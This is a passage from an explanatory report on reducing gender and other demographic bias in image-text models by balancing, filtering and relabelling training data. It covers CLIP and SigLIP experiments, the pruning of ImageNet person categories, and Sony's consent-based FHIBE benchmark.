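COCO is small enough to edit one photograph at a time. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested balancing at a much larger scale by training more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs from Google's WebLI dataset. They removed examples to balance each group's share of the data and its association with other attributes.

In the invented surfing collection, 40 of the 300 images of men and 10 of the 200 images of women show surfing. Discarding 100 images of men at random equalises the group shares but leaves the association between gender and surfing as strong as before. To remove the association as well, a researcher could keep only 10 of the surfing men and 190 of the other men. This leaves 200 men and 200 women, with 10 surfers in each group, but discards 60% of the surfing images.

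The algorithm gives every example a weight q between 0 and 1, which determines its chance of staying in the collection. Up to a small tolerance, the weights must satisfy two conditions:

average of q × (s − π) = 0

average of q × (s − π) × y = 0

Here s is 1 if an example shows the group and 0 otherwise, π is the group's target share, and y is 1 if the example has a particular label, such as an occupation. The first condition sets the group's share of the whole collection, and the second sets the same share among examples with that label. The researchers could meet these conditions while keeping 90% of the data.

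Gender and occupation were inferred both by running a classifier on the image and by searching the text for keywords. Each method can miss something the other detects. For example, a caption may mention a "female judge" when the classifier doesn't recognise her occupation. Errors in the inferred labels would leave some of the imbalance in place.

Some models were also trained on data balanced for 42 other things that might link gender to occupations indirectly, such as computers, tools and briefcases. For example, a cockpit looks like machinery, so a model could still associate pilots with men if machinery appears mostly with men elsewhere in the data.

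### What balancing changed in CLIP

The researchers first tested whether the models were biased toward one gender in general. They used about 8,000 images from ImageNet, most of which show no people, and compared the probabilities of the labels "man" and "woman". A model should give both labels equal probability when it has no evidence of gender. Balancing the data brought the models closer to equal probabilities, and balancing the 42 extra items often helped further. Training on more of the original data did not help.

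The association tests compared how strongly the models linked occupations with pictures of men and with pictures of women. Balancing gender and occupation in the data weakened these links. Adding the 42 items made the result worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues switched some models between original and balanced data partway through training. A model's general preference for one gender depended mainly on the data used last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Associations changed more gradually and depended on how long the model had trained on each version, regardless of the order. A short period of extra training on balanced data can therefore correct a general preference, but reducing associations takes longer, so they recommend balancing the data from the start.

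These switches are good evidence that the data cause the bias, because the same type of model became either more biased or less biased depending on its training data. The models could still tell men from women about as well as before, so a loss of that ability does not explain the reductions in bias.

Balancing the data made the models better at classifying images but worse at matching photographs with captions. The researchers traced both effects to a smaller proportion of examples with people, since balancing had removed about a quarter of the adults that a detector found in the data. ImageNet pictures seldom show people and COCO pictures often do, so the change improved results on ImageNet and worsened them on COCO. Randomly removing examples with people had the same effects on accuracy. The researchers don't report whether random removal also changed the bias, so having fewer pictures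 of people could explain some of the reduction in bias.

Balancing did not always reduce accuracy. The team also trained SigLIP models, a newer relative of CLIP, on WebLI data from which they had removed poorly matching image-text pairs. In these models, balancing raised accuracy at finding the right caption for a COCO image from 86.0% to 87.1%, and ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5%.

Considerable bias remained in the SigLIP models after balancing. The researchers showed the models pictures of a man and a woman and asked which one had a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation in a set of face portraits, the model's choices split about 69 to 31 between the genders without balancing and 65 to 35 with it. Across three sets of pictures, balancing reduced such gaps by 12% to 28%. The researchers conclude that balancing helps but is not enough on its own. They leave the target share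 open because the right reference depends on the use.

### Changing languages and quality filters

More recent retraining has changed other features of the data. In their experiment with collections of 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs, Google's Wang and colleagues also increased the share of languages that are rare online. Their measure of representation bias, a disparity score where lower is better, fell at all three sizes:

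| Pairs in the collection | Before language rebalancing | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 38.2 | 35.2 |
| 10 billion | 36.4 | 32.6 |
| 100 billion | 35.5 | 32.7 |

Changing the languages helped about as much as using 100 times as many pairs. ImageNet errors rose by less than one percentage point at each size. The experiment changed many things about the pictures at once, so it can't show which change reduced the bias.

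Nobody has retrained models to test every kind of filter, but comparisons of existing models offer some evidence. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested how well 194 models could tell whether celebrities had blond hair. They scored each model by its accuracy on the group it did worst on, typically blond men. Models trained on more data tended to do better. Larger models did too, but when only model size varied, the larger model did worse more often than not.

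Models trained on the filtered collection DFN-5B had the highest average score on this test, 86.2%. But Ghate and colleagues found the strongest associations with pleasantness in models trained on DFN data. A filter may therefore help models recognise people who don't fit a stereotype without weakening other stereotypes.

Sarridis and colleagues also report a 25-point advantage for curated over unfiltered data. This is weak evidence about how filtering affects bias against people, because the test used pictures of cars and the comparison is between averages for groups of models that may differ in design.

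### Removing labels from ImageNet

Balancing a dataset makes sense only if its labels are worth keeping. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) questioned whether this was true of ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and some of them were slurs.

Twelve graduate students marked 1,593 categories as unsafe. Some were offensive in themselves. Others, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", could cause offence if software applied them to the wrong person. Yang and colleagues planned to remove all of these categories, which contained about 600,000 images.

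They next asked crowdworkers how easily they could picture each of the remaining 1,239 categories, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 158 scored at least 4, including "skier" and "cashier". The researchers recommended not training models on the other 1,081, such as "vegetarian" and "philanthropist". About 11% of the images in the people categories would remain after both steps.

Labels for traits that aren't visible in a picture encourage stereotypes because search engines return the most distinctive examples. A search for "Bahamian" may return people in traditional costume, although most people from the Bahamas can't be identified as Bahamian from a photograph. A model could then learn that the costume defines the group.

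Yang and colleagues tested how well a model could learn 143 of the safe categories. It was right 53.0% of the time on those that were hard to picture, compared with less than 1% for random guessing. The model scored 89% on "ancient" (someone who lived in ancient times) because many of the pictures showed old objects, so a high score doesn't mean that the label is visible in a person.

How easily people can picture a word is also an imperfect test. "Daughter" scored 5.0, perhaps because workers thought of their own daughters, and "mother" stayed in the collection even though its pictures mostly show women holding children.

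### Balancing without publishing labels

Of the 158 remaining categories, 139 had at least 100 images, and workers labelled gender, skin colour and age in 100 images from each. On average, 6.2% of the images were labelled as showing someone with dark skin. The share was 66.4% for "rapper" and 51.9% for "first lady", the latter because most of those pictures showed Michelle Obama.

Yang and colleagues proposed a website where users could choose a target, such as equal numbers of men and women, and receive a smaller set of images that met it. They decided not to publish the labels, because a wrong label could distress the person pictured.

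Even a balanced set could reveal some labels. If a category mostly showed women, a user could guess that any image missing from the balanced version had the label "female". To make this harder, the tool would always leave out 10% of the smallest group as well. In a category with 80 images of men and 20 of women, it would keep 18 of each and discard the other 64.

Small groups limit what this method can do. The tool required at least 10 images from each group, so it could balance only 131 categories by gender, 117 by skin colour and 81 by age. Balancing gender and skin colour together would have left too few images. Because the labels are private, other researchers can't use them to check whether a model makes more errors for one group.

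Yang and colleagues didn't train models on the balanced images, so their work doesn't show how much the changes would reduce bias. The changes would also have had little effect on most models trained on ImageNet, because developers usually train them on a subset of 1,000 categories. Only three of those categories describe people, and all three passed both checks.

### Photographs taken with consent

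Asking people to take part avoids some of these problems. Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025, has 10,318 images of 1,981 paid participants from 81 countries, according to Particle.news' *Sony AI Releases Consent-Based Global Image Benchmark to Audit Bias*. Participants gave informed consent, reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and can have their images removed.

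A few earlier collections also had consent and self-reported labels. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, explain that these had little geographical diversity and lacked the pixel-level annotations that many vision tasks need. Nature Asia reported that the team compared FHIBE with 27 existing datasets and found that it set a higher standard for diversity and consent. The team also acknowledged that FHIBE was difficult and expensive to make.

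In early tests with FHIBE, some widely used models were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, and some gave stereotyped answers about people's occupations. Because participants stated their own pronouns, the difference in accuracy can't come from observers misjudging their gender. The tests don't show whether the models' training data caused that difference.

FHIBE is for evaluating models, not training them. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) says its purpose is to test fairness and robustness across people, cameras and surroundings. At less than a tenth the size of COCO's training set, it is too small to replace the collections used to train models, but it could show whether retraining a model on different data had reduced its bias. Comparisons within a single country would be much less certain, because FHIBE averages only about 24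 participants per country.
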